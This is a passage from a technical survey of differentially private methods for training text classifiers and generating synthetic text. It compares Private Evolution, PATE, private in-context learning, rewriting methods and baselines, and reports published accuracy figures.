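Accuracy in the upper thirties is mostly out of reach, and accuracy in the low thirties is possible without private data. Training on medical abstracts invented by GPT-3.5 gave 31.9%, and using votes from 75,316 real abstracts added half a percentage point. The guided diffusion method scored one point above untuned GPT-3.5. Part of its score may come from the diffusion models' training text, since the models are newer than the 2023 abstracts, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. Its accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 32.7% from ε = 1 to ε = 4, so noise isn't what limits it.

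### Text that the generator knows less well

Reviews of businesses and medical abstracts are common on the web, so a language model's training data includes many of them. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) tested private generators on specialist documents, some available only under a data use agreement. It compared Private Evolution with Yue and colleagues' fine-tuned generator on five datasets. The table shows F1 scores at ε = 1, each averaged over three classifiers.

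| Dataset | Documents | Majority-class baseline | Private Evolution | Fine-tuned generator | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific text on hallmarks of cancer | 10,301 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 71.6 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 620 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 73.1 |
| Patients' posts on drug side effects | 5,102 | 41.8 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 80.7 |
| Financial news | 3,876 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 76.8 |
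| Refugee law cases | 7,999 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 64.9 |

The task closest to classifying whole PubMed abstracts is the cancer task, which sorts scientific texts averaging 37 tokens, about a sentence or two, into ten classes. Both generators failed on it at ε = 1. At ε = 4, the fine-tuned generator reached only 15.5, compared with 71.6 for real data.

The two methods fail for different reasons. Without privacy, the fine-tuned generator scored 52.0 on the cancer task, so it can learn the specialist language, but the noise added for privacy prevents it from doing so. Sun and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text requires larger changes to the model, which clipping and noise then distort, and that long documents force smaller batches. Private Evolution scored only 15.8 even without noise, because a public model not trained on the private texts rarely generates anything close to them. With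 less performance to lose, its scores changed little between ε = 4 and ε = 0.5 on most datasets.

Private Evolution clearly succeeded only on patients' posts, where it scored 56.0 against a baseline of 41.8. But the classifier trained on real posts reached 80.7, and the synthetic posts didn't sound like social media. In one example at ε = 0.5, the real post was a blunt complaint of a few words, but Private Evolution produced a long, orderly list of symptoms. The fine-tuned generator got the length and general sense right but wrote a single vague sentence about side effects.

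Results also depend on the choice of classifier. On financial news at ε = 1, classifiers trained on the fine-tuned generator's text averaged 49.4, but the best scored 69.6. A conference that tried only one classifier on its synthetic text could therefore badly misjudge the text.

### Generators without repeated rounds or fine-tuning

Two further methods change where the private documents enter. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, protect each word as the model chooses it. Before every word, a language model assigns a score to each word in its vocabulary. The program computes these scores once from a prompt without private text ($\phi_{\text{pub}}$) and once for each of $B$ private documents placed in the prompt ($\phi_i$). It then combines them into

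$$\bar\phi=\phi_{\text{pub}}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\operatorname{clip}_C(\phi_i-\phi_{\text{pub}}),$$

where the clipping limits each difference to the range from $-C$ to $C$. Replacing a private document with an empty one changes any score by at most $C/B$. The next word is a random draw that favours high scores, and this randomness provides the privacy, so no separate noise is necessary. Every word uses some of the budget, which makes long documents more expensive.

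The difference from the public scores matters because most of a model's scores reflect grammar and general knowledge, which aren't private. Vinod and colleagues found that these differences vary about ten times less than the full scores. An earlier method clipped the full scores and needed a $C$ of about 8 to 10, while theirs works with about 1. A smaller $C$ allows a smaller $B$, and each extra document in $B$ requires another run of the model for every word. On medical, legal and commercial text, their method needed 8 to 16 times less computation for the same privacy and quality. The method requires access to the scores, so it suits models with open weights.

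Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, address the case where no single organisation is allowed to hold all the documents, such as when reviewers keep their drafts on their own computers. Each device computes an embedding of its text, compresses it with a random projection and finds which cell of a random grid it falls in. With the help of two servers that don't cooperate, the system finds the cells that contain many texts and releases a noisy average embedding for each. Another model then turns the averages into text. Each user takes part in only two short phases, whereas Private Evolution needs every user again in each round. On four benchmarks, the synthetic text was about as useful as text from the best method with a central data holder.

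Bao and colleagues also designed the method to keep its output away from texts that have few close neighbours. This gives unusual reviewers more protection than differential privacy alone requires. The drawback for a classifier is that rare kinds of review are unlikely to appear in its training set. The method doesn't assume that labels are public, so somebody would have to label the artificial reviews before training on them.

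### When synthetic text beats direct private training

Synthetic text has the clearest advantage when there are few private documents and the generator's training data already covers the subject. On the ICLR 2023 reviews, direct private training did no better than always predicting the most common label, while Private Evolution with GPT-3.5 scored 11 points higher on both tasks at ε = 1. This comparison somewhat favors synthetic text, because unsuitable settings may explain part of the failure of direct training. A small linear classifier on frozen embeddings would be a stronger baseline for a dataset of this size.

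With more data or a looser budget, direct training catches up. The PubMed results show the crossover. The table gives next-word accuracy for BERT-small.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training on 75,316 abstracts | 30.4% | 32.5% | 34.1% |
| Private Evolution with GPT-3.5 | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Direct training improves as the noise shrinks, while the quality of the synthetic text depends mostly on GPT-3.5. On the 1.9 million Yelp reviews, the evidence at ε = 4 is mixed. On both tasks, Yue and colleagues found direct training better by less than a point, while Xie and colleagues found synthetic reviews from the privately fine-tuned GPT-2 Large better by about one point.

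In these comparisons, each directly trained classifier has its own budget. If a conference trains one classifier to predict subject area and another to predict rating from the same reviews, each at ε = 1, their combined ε is about 1.5 with careful accounting. One synthetic dataset at ε = 1 would serve both tasks and any the conference thinks of later. A single classifier that predicts several labels at once would reduce this advantage, but only for labels chosen in advance.

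Synthetic text also allows tuning without further privacy loss, as long as the tuning doesn't use the real documents. A conference can try a hundred learning rates on synthetic reviews, with some of those reviews held out for validation. Using real reviews to choose the best classifier would draw on private data again. Yue and colleagues selected their best classifier with 5,000 real validation reviews, and their ε covers only the training reviews.

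## Adding noise to predictions or to the documents themselves

Noise can also be added after training, or before anyone collects the documents. A conference could train ordinary models on its reviews, keep the models secret and add noise only to their predictions. Alternatively, each reviewer could randomise their review on their own computer, so that the conference never holds the original.

### Noisy votes

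The best-known way to randomise answers is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced. The conference splits its reviews into disjoint slices and trains an ordinary classifier, called a teacher, on each slice. To label a new document $x$, every teacher votes. The program adds noise to the vote counts and returns the class with the highest noisy count:

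$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)\right\}.$$

Here $n_j(x)$ is the number of votes for class $j$, and Lap(1/γ) is Laplace noise of scale 1/γ, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Private Evolution also uses noisy votes, but to select artificial reviews rather than a label.

Each teacher has only one vote, even if it memorises its slice, so replacing one review lowers one count by at most 1 and raises another by at most 1. Each answer is therefore private with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. The teachers can be any kind of model and can be trained without clipping.

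Every answer uses some of the budget, however. Papernot and colleagues bound the total for $T$ answers by

$$\varepsilon=4T\gamma^2+2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With γ = 0.05, 100 answers give a total ε of about 5.8 at δ = $10^{-5}$, and 1,000 answers give about 26 at δ = $10^{-6}$. The conference therefore has the teachers label only a limited number of public documents, trains a new classifier, the student, on those labels, and publishes it. The student can answer any number of questions without increasing ε because its training is post-processing.

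The bound is loose when nearly all the teachers vote for the same class, because one changed vote then almost never affects the answer and the privacy loss is far below 2γ. An analysis that takes this into account gave ε = 2.04 for a student that reached 98.00% accuracy on the MNIST digits, compared with 97% at ε = 8 for Abadi and colleagues' DP-SGD. The lower ε depends on the private votes, so publishing it also reveals a little about them.

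PATE is a poor fit for the ICLR reviews. With 100 teachers, each would learn from 84 reviews, fewer than two of them about neuroscience. At γ = 0.05, the noise added to each vote count has a standard deviation of 28, which is large compared with 100 votes. With fewer teachers, each would learn from more reviews, but there would be fewer votes and the same amount of noise. The conference would also need public documents that resemble its reviews.

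### Prompts as voters

A language model can replace a teacher and needs far fewer records. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by the document to classify, and the model predicts the label while its weights stay fixed. The model's answers can leak these examples, and a user may even use a crafted prompt to make it repeat them.

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) combined this with noisy voting. For each question, the program draws a random sample of the private examples, divides it among ten prompts with four examples each, and counts the answers for each label. It adds Gaussian noise to the counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count. The privacy budget covers 10,000 questions.

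This is feasible because each question uses a random sample of only about 40 of the roughly 8,000 examples. By the central-limit formula from the accounting section, noise with a standard deviation of about 3 is then enough for ε = 1. If the same 40 examples answered every question, the standard deviation would have to be about 530, far larger than the ten votes being counted.

The table gives accuracy in percent with two GPT-3 models. Davinci has about 100 times as many parameters as Babbage.

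| Task | Model | No private examples | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Ten prompts, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | Babbage | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 | Davinci | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Amazon reviews (sentiment, 2 classes) | Babbage | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| AGNews (news topic, 4 classes) | Babbage | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| TREC (question topic, 6 classes) | Babbage | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
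| TREC | Davinci | 79.6 | 73.3 | 84.5 | 85.9 |

The noise barely lowers accuracy at ε = 8, but on the sentiment tasks the private examples improve accuracy only slightly in the first place. With Davinci on TREC, the private answers at ε = 1 are less accurate than answers given without any examples. Because there are only ten votes, noise can change the result when the vote is split. With two classes and noise of standard deviation 3 on each count, the noise almost never changes a unanimous vote, but it flips a vote of seven to three about one time in six.

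Wu and colleagues point out that their 95.8% accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 3 beats the 94.6% from the best private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. Most of that lead comes from their language model, Davinci, which scored 94.2% without seeing any private data. They acknowledge that the fine-tuned classifier can also answer any number of questions. If another company runs the language model, that company receives the private examples in readable form, because the privacy guarantee covers only what users can learn from the answers.

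Counting votes also discards how confident each answer was. In *Private PoEtry*, Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) use one prompt per example and multiply the probabilities that the prompts give to each label. To limit the influence of any one example, they raise every probability below 0.135 to that value. They then draw the label at random, favouring labels with a high product. At ε = 4, the chance of drawing each label is proportional to its product. If each of eight prompts gives the right label 60% and another label 20%, the right one is $3^8$ = 6,561 times as likely to be drawn as the other.

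With eight examples and Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, this method gave the following accuracy in percent at ε = 4.

| Method | AGNews | DBpedia (14 classes) | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private examples | 65.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| Noisy vote counts | 65.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Multiplied probabilities | 86.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Eight examples, no privacy | 87.5 | 89.9 | 80.5 |

Here ε = 4 covers only a single answer. The experiments ask 100 questions of each set of eight examples, so the total by simple addition is ε = 400. The paper also compares the method with an older one that generates artificial examples under differential privacy and scored 79.8%, 81.9% and 76.3%. The older method's ε of 4 covers every later question, because the artificial examples can be reused. It therefore gives a much stronger guarantee despite its lower scores, although it treats the labels as public.

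Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, choose the examples most similar to each question instead of random ones. Each example has its own privacy budget, and the program drops the example once that budget is used up. Choosing similar examples improved accuracy over random ones, but in their classification tests each example could be used only once. At 40 examples per question, the 8,396 ICLR reviews would run out after 209 answers.

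### A store of examples with a fixed budget

In *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, Abouelenein and Torki (2026) publish a datastore containing a noisy summary of the labelled examples. They publish it only once, so answering each question uses no additional privacy budget.

1. Turn every training text into a vector with Phi-4-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft.
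2. Draw 24 random planes through the origin and record on which side of each plane the vector lies. The 24 answers assign the text to one of about 16.8 million buckets, and similar texts tend to share a bucket.
3. Count how many texts with each label fall into each bucket.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new planes until there are four tables of counts.
5. Add Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to every count.

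To classify a new text, the program finds its bucket in each table, adds the four sets of noisy counts and picks the label with the highest total. One training text adds 1 to a single count in each of the four tables, so the sensitivity is 4 and the release is private with δ = 0. Empty buckets need noise too, because a missing bucket would reveal that no training text fell there. With 14 classes, the four tables hold about 940 million noisy counts.

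Abouelenein and Torki tested the datastore on seven classification tasks and compared it with an ordinary nearest-neighbour method, kNN-Prompting, on the same texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training texts | No privacy | ε = 5 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6 classes) | 5,452 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 8,000 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 87.9 | 64.5 |
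| AGNews (4 classes) | 8,000 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 8,000 | 93.3 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| CR (product reviews, 2 classes) | 1,775 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| MR (film reviews, 2 classes) | 8,662 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| MPQA (opinions, 2 classes) | 8,603 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| Average drop in points | | | 2.6 | 6.0 | 14.1 |

The paper prints an average drop of 5.0 points at ε = 1, but its own figures for the seven datasets average to 6.0.

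TREC and DBpedia, which have the most classes, lose the most accuracy to noise. On SUBJ, accuracy is about 87% at every ε from 1 to 8, so its six-point loss probably comes from sorting the texts into buckets. Accuracy on the two-class datasets is suspiciously robust to noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 57, yet accuracy on the film reviews hardly changes. The buckets must therefore contain hundreds of texts that mostly share a label, which suggests that Phi-4-Mini had already separated praise from criticism and the private data was needed only to label the two groups.

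Abouelenein and Torki don't report the no-private-data baseline for Phi-4-Mini, so the average drop of 2.6 points doesn't show how much the private texts contributed. The closest substitutes are Romijnders and colleagues' results without examples for Qwen3-4B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracies were 65.4% and 61.4% on AGNews, 71.2% and 73.7% on DBpedia, and 68.4% and 76.5% on TREC. Accuracy with the datastore at ε = 5 is 11 to 27 points higher, so the private texts probably helped a lot on these three tasks, though the models and prompts differ. At ε = 0.1, accuracy with the datastore is lower than that of either model without examples on DBpedia and TREC. The gain is probably small on the sentiment tasks, since GPT-3 Davinci classified 94.2% of the SST-2 film-review sentences correctly without examples.

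A membership inference attack on the DBpedia datastore was right 70.2% of the time without noise, 57.2% at ε = 5 and 53.6% at ε = 3, compared with 50% for guessing. The 53.6% figure appears in the paper's abstract right after the accuracy at ε = 5, but it is the result for ε = 3.

### Noise before collection

All the methods so far, apart from Bao and colleagues' distributed system, need an organisation that holds the real documents and that the authors trust. Local differential privacy removes this requirement. Each author runs a randomised procedure $M$ on their own document and sends only the result. For any two documents $x$ and $x'$ and any output $z$,

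$$\Pr[M(x)=z]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=z].$$

There is no larger dataset for a document to hide in, so any two possible documents count as neighbours.

This greatly reduces accuracy even for simple data. Suppose each reviewer reports only a rating, with five options, at ε = 1. Under randomised response, a standard method, the reviewer reports the true rating with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+4)$, which is 40.5%, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. The conference's estimate of the number of strong rejects from 8,396 such reports would have a standard error of about 128, when the true number is 50. With a trusted organiser and the same ε, the noise on that count had a standard deviation of only 3.2.

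Text is much harder because there are so many possible documents. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, considers ATIS, a small dataset of spoken questions about flights with a vocabulary of 941 words and at most 46 words per question. That allows about $6\times10^{136}$ possible questions, and local differential privacy has to make all of them hard to tell apart. Randomised response over that many options would need an ε of about 315 to return the true question half the time. A method that preserves only the meaning can use a smaller ε, but the calculation helps explain why budgets for rewritten text often run into the hundreds.

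The definition also limits what a rewritten review can reveal about its label. If the 12 ICLR subject areas were equally common, nobody could identify the area of a review rewritten at ε = 1 more than $e/(e+11)$, or about 20%, of the time, no matter how good the rewriting is. A classifier trained on thousands of such reviews might do better on unmodified reviews, because some of the errors average out, but it would learn very little from each rewritten one.

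### Replacing words one at a time

According to *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022), treating any two inputs as neighbours often makes it difficult to get a satisfactory trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Most proposals for anonymising text therefore work on single words, and many use a weaker guarantee called metric differential privacy. In the form that *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) gives, the bound depends on the distance $d$ between two inputs:

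$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=z]}{\Pr[M(x')=z]}\le e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}.$$

*Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) explains that the idea comes from location privacy, where a phone can hide which street its owner is on without hiding the city. The distance between words is usually the distance between their embeddings, so the guarantee makes "Boston" hard to distinguish from "Dallas" but may leave it easy to distinguish from "inhales".

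The basic mechanism, which *TEM* (2021) calls Madlib, looks up a word's embedding, adds random noise to it and outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. Enough noise to protect anything makes the text incoherent. In an example from *ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021), a method of this kind, applied to the phrases it identified as private, turned a request for flights on January first 1992 from Boston to San Francisco into one for "february inhales 1923 from boston to san mostrar".

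The guarantee also weakens quickly as texts get longer. *1-Diffractor* (2024) extends it from words to sentences by adding the distances between corresponding words. Two 400-word reviews whose words are on average one unit apart are therefore 400 units apart, and an ε of 1 per word allows the probability of a given output to differ between them by a factor of $e^{400}$. The guarantee covers only texts of equal length, so it does not hide the number of words in a review.

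Because the noise is added to each word separately, an attacker can use the surrounding words to help guess the original. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines how language models can exploit this to reconstruct a text, and discusses the dangers of using word-level methods to protect whole documents. The content of a review is a further risk to the reviewer, as Wang and Luo's experiments showed.

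### Rewriting whole sentences, and the error in ADePT

Rewriting methods treat the whole text as one unit. Krishna and colleagues' ADePT, developed at Amazon Alexa, uses an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses a sentence into a vector $r$ and whose decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. ADePT shortens the vector to a length of at most $C$, adds noise and decodes the result:

$$r'=r\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|r\|_2}\right)+\eta .$$

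The flight request above became "what are the flights on thursday going from dallas to san francisco". This sentence is fluent and can still be used to train a classifier to recognize requests for flight information. To keep the sentence and label consistent, ADePT puts the label in front of the sentence before encoding and has the decoder generate both.

Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers on rewritten versions of ATIS and SNIPS, which contain about 5,500 and 14,500 sentences, to recognise the intent of a request. ADePT generally gave higher accuracy than word replacement at the same success rate for membership inference. More noise didn't always lower accuracy, because the decoder sometimes changed the entire sentence or repeated one word several times.

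Habernal proved that ADePT with Laplace noise does not satisfy the guarantee its paper claimed. The scale of Laplace noise has to match the largest possible $\ell_1$ distance between two vectors (the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates). ADePT's clipping instead limits each vector's straight-line length to $C$. Krishna and colleagues took the sensitivity to be $2C$, which is correct for straight-line distance but not for $\ell_1$ distance.

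The problem appears even with two numbers per vector. Clipping leaves $(\tfrac23C,\tfrac23C)$ and $(-\tfrac23C,-\tfrac23C)$ unchanged because each has a straight-line length of about 0.94$C$, but their $\ell_1$ distance is $\tfrac83C$, which exceeds the claimed sensitivity of $2C$. With $n$ numbers per vector, the true sensitivity is $2C\sqrt n$, so the actual ε is $\sqrt n$ times the claimed one. Krishna and colleagues don't state $n$, but for typical values of 32 to 1,024, a reported ε of 1 would really be about 6 to 32. In Habernal's simulation with vectors of 32 numbers and no limit on their length before clipping, almost every pair violated the claimed bound.

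Gaussian noise, which gave ADePT its best results, needs only the straight-line bound, so it avoids this error. But *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that the classical formula for scaling the noise is valid only for ε below 1. Both versions of ADePT also have a separate leak. Krishna and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the private sentences without noise, and *DP-Rewrite* (2022) showed that it memorised them. Adding noise while rewriting can't undo this. DP-BART trains its autoencoder on unrelated public text instead.

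The accuracy that Krishna and colleagues measured therefore has no valid ε. Habernal expects accuracy to fall once the noise is large enough for the claimed guarantee. He says he wanted to get such proofs written out in full, not to criticise the researchers or the peer reviewers.

### Why these budgets can't be compared

An ε from a rewriting method describes a different promise from an ε for DP-SGD, even if the two numbers are equal.

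| Method | What one ε covers | What counts as neighbouring | Who sees the real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | The finished classifier | Datasets that differ in one document | The organisation that trains it |
| Noisy voting with prompts | A fixed number of answers | Datasets that differ in one example | The organisation and whoever runs the model |
| Private datastore | The published tables | Datasets that differ in one document | The organisation that builds them |
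| Document rewriting | One rewritten document | Any two documents | Only the author |
| Word replacement with a metric | One word, per unit of distance | Any two words, at a strength that depends on their distance | Only the author |

A local guarantee implies one for the trained classifier, but not the reverse. If every reviewer rewrites their review with local ε = 4, then by post-processing, any classifier trained on the results has an ε of at most 4 when one review is replaced. A classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4, however, offers no protection against the conference's own staff. Converting a word-replacement guarantee to one for whole documents requires the document's length and the largest distance between words, and the resulting ε is usually too large to be meaningful.

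Even among rewriting methods, the same ε can change a text by different amounts. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, looked for values of ε at which four methods change a text about equally, measured by the similarity between embeddings of the original and altered texts.

| Method | Unit | ε at similarity 0.2 | ε at similarity 0.8 |
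|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | Word | 1.6 | 3 |
| DP-MLM | Token | 20 | 125 |
| DP-Prompt | Token | 35 | 65 |
| DP-BART | Document | 300 | 1,400 |

The ε values for DP-MLM, DP-BART and TEM cannot be compared directly because they cover different units. DP-MLM's 20 applies to each token, so simple addition gives 2,000 for a message of 100 tokens, while DP-BART's 300 covers a whole document. Neither total is a meaningful limit on privacy loss. TEM's values are the lowest, but they apply per word and per unit of distance.

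### What people choose

Meisenbacher and colleagues calibrated the methods in this way for a survey of 721 people in 41 countries. Participants imagined asking ChatGPT about a medical condition or booking a doctor's appointment through a chatbot. For each message, they used a slider to view the original and four altered versions, and chose the one they would let the service store. Each participant did this ten times.

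Participants kept the original text in 59.1% of the 7,210 responses, and chose the mildest alteration in 22.5% and the strongest in 2.3%. Yet they scored an average of 6.18 out of 7 on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns, higher than participants in two earlier studies. The method of alteration influenced their decisions more than the sensitivity of the message or the stated reason for collecting it, though all the effects were small. They accepted stronger alteration from DP-BART and DP-Prompt, which generate new text, than from TEM and DP-MLM, which replace words or tokens and often produce nonsense. One participant wrote, "I chose the sentences which made the most sense written down."

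The researchers showed participants each method's uncorrected output, so part of the reluctance may come from stray characters and grammatical errors that a finished product would remove. Both scenarios were medical, and some participants said they hadn't fully understood the task.

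## Comparing private accuracy with the right baseline

Researchers often judge a private classifier only by how far its accuracy falls below that of the same classifier trained without noise. A method that ignored the private documents would look perfect by that measure, because noise would not lower its accuracy. Detecting this requires comparison with a baseline that uses no private data, and the accuracy of that baseline has risen quickly as language models have improved.

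### How much a pretrained model already knows

Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *ContinuousBench* on three datasets common in research on DP synthetic text: ICLR 2023 reviews with their five ratings; IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative; and Yelp business reviews labelled the same way. They used Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model from 2025 with four billion parameters. They first gave it only a prompt, then fine-tuned copies with LoRA on three kinds of text. The synthetic ICLR reviews came from a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on the real ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

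| Training text | ICLR rating | IMDB sentiment | Yelp sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 51.3 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Synthetic reviews, ε = 10 | 55.4 | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Synthetic reviews, no privacy | 57.9 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| Real reviews, no privacy | 61.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 |

On the two sentiment tasks, all the accuracies, from no training to training on the real reviews, are within three points of each other. The IMDB test set has 5,000 reviews, so an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The half-point difference between private and non-private synthetic text could easily be due to chance.

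The ICLR column undercuts some of the results in earlier sections. With a prompt alone, Gemma 3 4B reached 51.3%, slightly more than the 50.8% that RoBERTa-base reached in Xie and colleagues' experiments after ordinary training on all 8,396 real reviews. A conference that privately trains RoBERTa-base is therefore unlikely to do better, at any ε, than one that runs Gemma on its own computers and uses none of the reviews' privacy budget. (The guarantee would still not cover Gemma's pretraining text, the objection discussed earlier.)

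Liu and colleagues call all three datasets nearly saturated. That describes the sentiment tasks better than the ICLR ratings, where training on the real reviews still adds 10.6 points. The room for improvement also depends on the model. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gained 19 points from training on the real reviews, rising from 39.5% with its best prompt to 58.5%. Larger models released since then would probably gain less than 10.6 points.

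Public models can also do well on image benchmarks without any private training data. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2025) reports that a large public model scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10 without seeing any of its training images. On medical images, the same model had an AUC of 59.1% for chest X-rays and 50.7% for retinal photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Methods that work on CIFAR-10 may also fail on medical images. For example, training on several altered copies of each image consistently helped private classifiers on CIFAR-10 but mostly hurt them on the retinal photographs.

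### The share of the possible gain

One can put the three accuracies into a single number, the share of the possible gain that private training keeps:

$$\text{share}=\frac{A_{\text{private}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{none}}$ is the baseline accuracy without private data, and $A_{\text{real}}$ is the non-private ceiling. For the ICLR ratings at ε = 10, the private method's gain over the baseline is (55.4 − 51.3)/(61.9 − 51.3) = 4.1/10.6, or about 39%, of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

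| | ICLR rating | IMDB sentiment | Yelp sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost compared with real reviews, ε = 10 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Private accuracy as a percentage of the ceiling | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Share of the possible gain, ε = 10 | 39% | 61% | 77% |
| Share of the possible gain, synthetic text without privacy | 62% | 79% | 90% |

On IMDB, the private classifier is 99% as accurate as the non-private one, but it misses about 40% of the accuracy that the real reviews could add. On the ICLR ratings, replacing the real reviews with synthetic ones removed 38% of the gain before any noise was added, and the noise removed another 23%. Some of the 38% loss may come from the training settings, since the runs on synthetic reviews made two passes through the data instead of three and used one-tenth the learning rate.

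The 39% share is less certain than the accuracies because it divides one small difference by another. With 2,798 test reviews, each ICLR accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which gives the share a standard error of roughly 11 percentage points. The share's true standard error is probably a little smaller, because all the classifiers were tested on the same reviews.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Liu and colleagues tried three prompt templates, with and without example reviews, and the best accuracy was 51.3%. Using the plainest prompt's 47.3% as the baseline would raise the share from 39% to 55%. The fair baseline is the best accuracy one can reach without the private data, which might be higher than any prompt gives. Xie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on text from an untuned generator, but Liu and colleagues did not do the same with Gemma, so 39% may overstate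 what the private reviews contributed.

Averaged over all the prompts, Gemma 3 4B correctly classified 69% of the reviews rated "marginally below the acceptance threshold" but only 44% of the more common "marginally above". It seems to have predicted the lower rating too often, and part of the gain from training may just come from correcting this. Noisy counts of the five ratings would allow a similar correction using a tiny part of the privacy budget.

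The share can be negative. Direct private training of RoBERTa-base on the ICLR ratings scored 32.0%, ten points below the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's invented reviews, so its share is −114%. The share can also exceed 100%. *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025) uses prompts without examples (ε = 0) as the lower bound and prompts with unprotected examples as the upper bound, but one of its private methods beat the upper bound on WikiLarge, a text simplification dataset.

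For methods that use the same model on the same task, ranking by share of the possible gain gives the same order as ranking by accuracy. The order can change when the baselines or ceilings differ. Private Evolution with GPT-3.5 at ε = 1 kept about a quarter of the possible gain on subject area and only an eighth on ICLR ratings, even though it ended 23.2 points below the non-private ceiling on subject area and 7.7 points below it on ratings. The possible gain was smaller on ratings because the real reviews could improve accuracy less.

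*SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison on specialist text described earlier, applying a similar formula to private generators on nine specialist datasets. Its baseline is random guessing or the majority class, whichever scores higher. On a set of clinical notes at ε = 4, a classifier trained on text from Private Evolution scored 66.3, compared with 52.5 for the majority class and 73.4 for a classifier trained on real data. The private classifier therefore achieved 66% of the real-data classifier's gain over the baseline. Some of its 13.8-point gain may come from the language model's pretraining, and a majority-class baseline can't separate that from the effect of the private votes.

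The share of the gain that each method kept varied widely between datasets. The generator EPSVec kept 76% on financial news, the highest figure for any private method in the study, but scored −128% on refugee law cases. A paper that tested EPSVec on only one of these datasets could have concluded either that it works well or that it works badly.

### Questions the model cannot answer in advance

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark on which the baseline without private data is low. Its questions concern facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and knowing the documents' style is not enough to answer them. The same pretrained Gemma model also generates the synthetic text and is then trained on it. In many earlier experiments, a strong model generated text for a much weaker classifier, as GPT-3.5 did for RoBERTa, so some of the improvement came simply from training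 on a stronger model's output.

The benchmark has two collections of about 200,000 documents each. The first describes invented creatures modelled on Pokémon, with new names, weights and fighting statistics, and abilities taken from real Pokémon data and assigned at random. A typical question asks for the ability of a creature called Boreling. About 200 documents contain the answer to each question. The second collection consists of news articles from September 2025. A language model wrote questions about the articles, and the team dropped those it could answer without reading them. The team then showed a model candidate articles one at a time, counted how many led it to the right answer, and kept the questions with at least 200 such articles.

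The private runs used settings close to current best practice, including batches 16 times larger than in ordinary training and about five times as much computation. The team chose the learning rate separately for each ε, and the stated budgets don't seem to account for the trials used to choose it. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly. At both values of ε, δ is about 0.0000016.

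| Training text | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Synthetic documents, ε = 10 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Synthetic documents, ε = 100 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| Real documents, direct private training, ε = 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Synthetic documents, no privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Real documents, no privacy | 96.4 | 70.4 |

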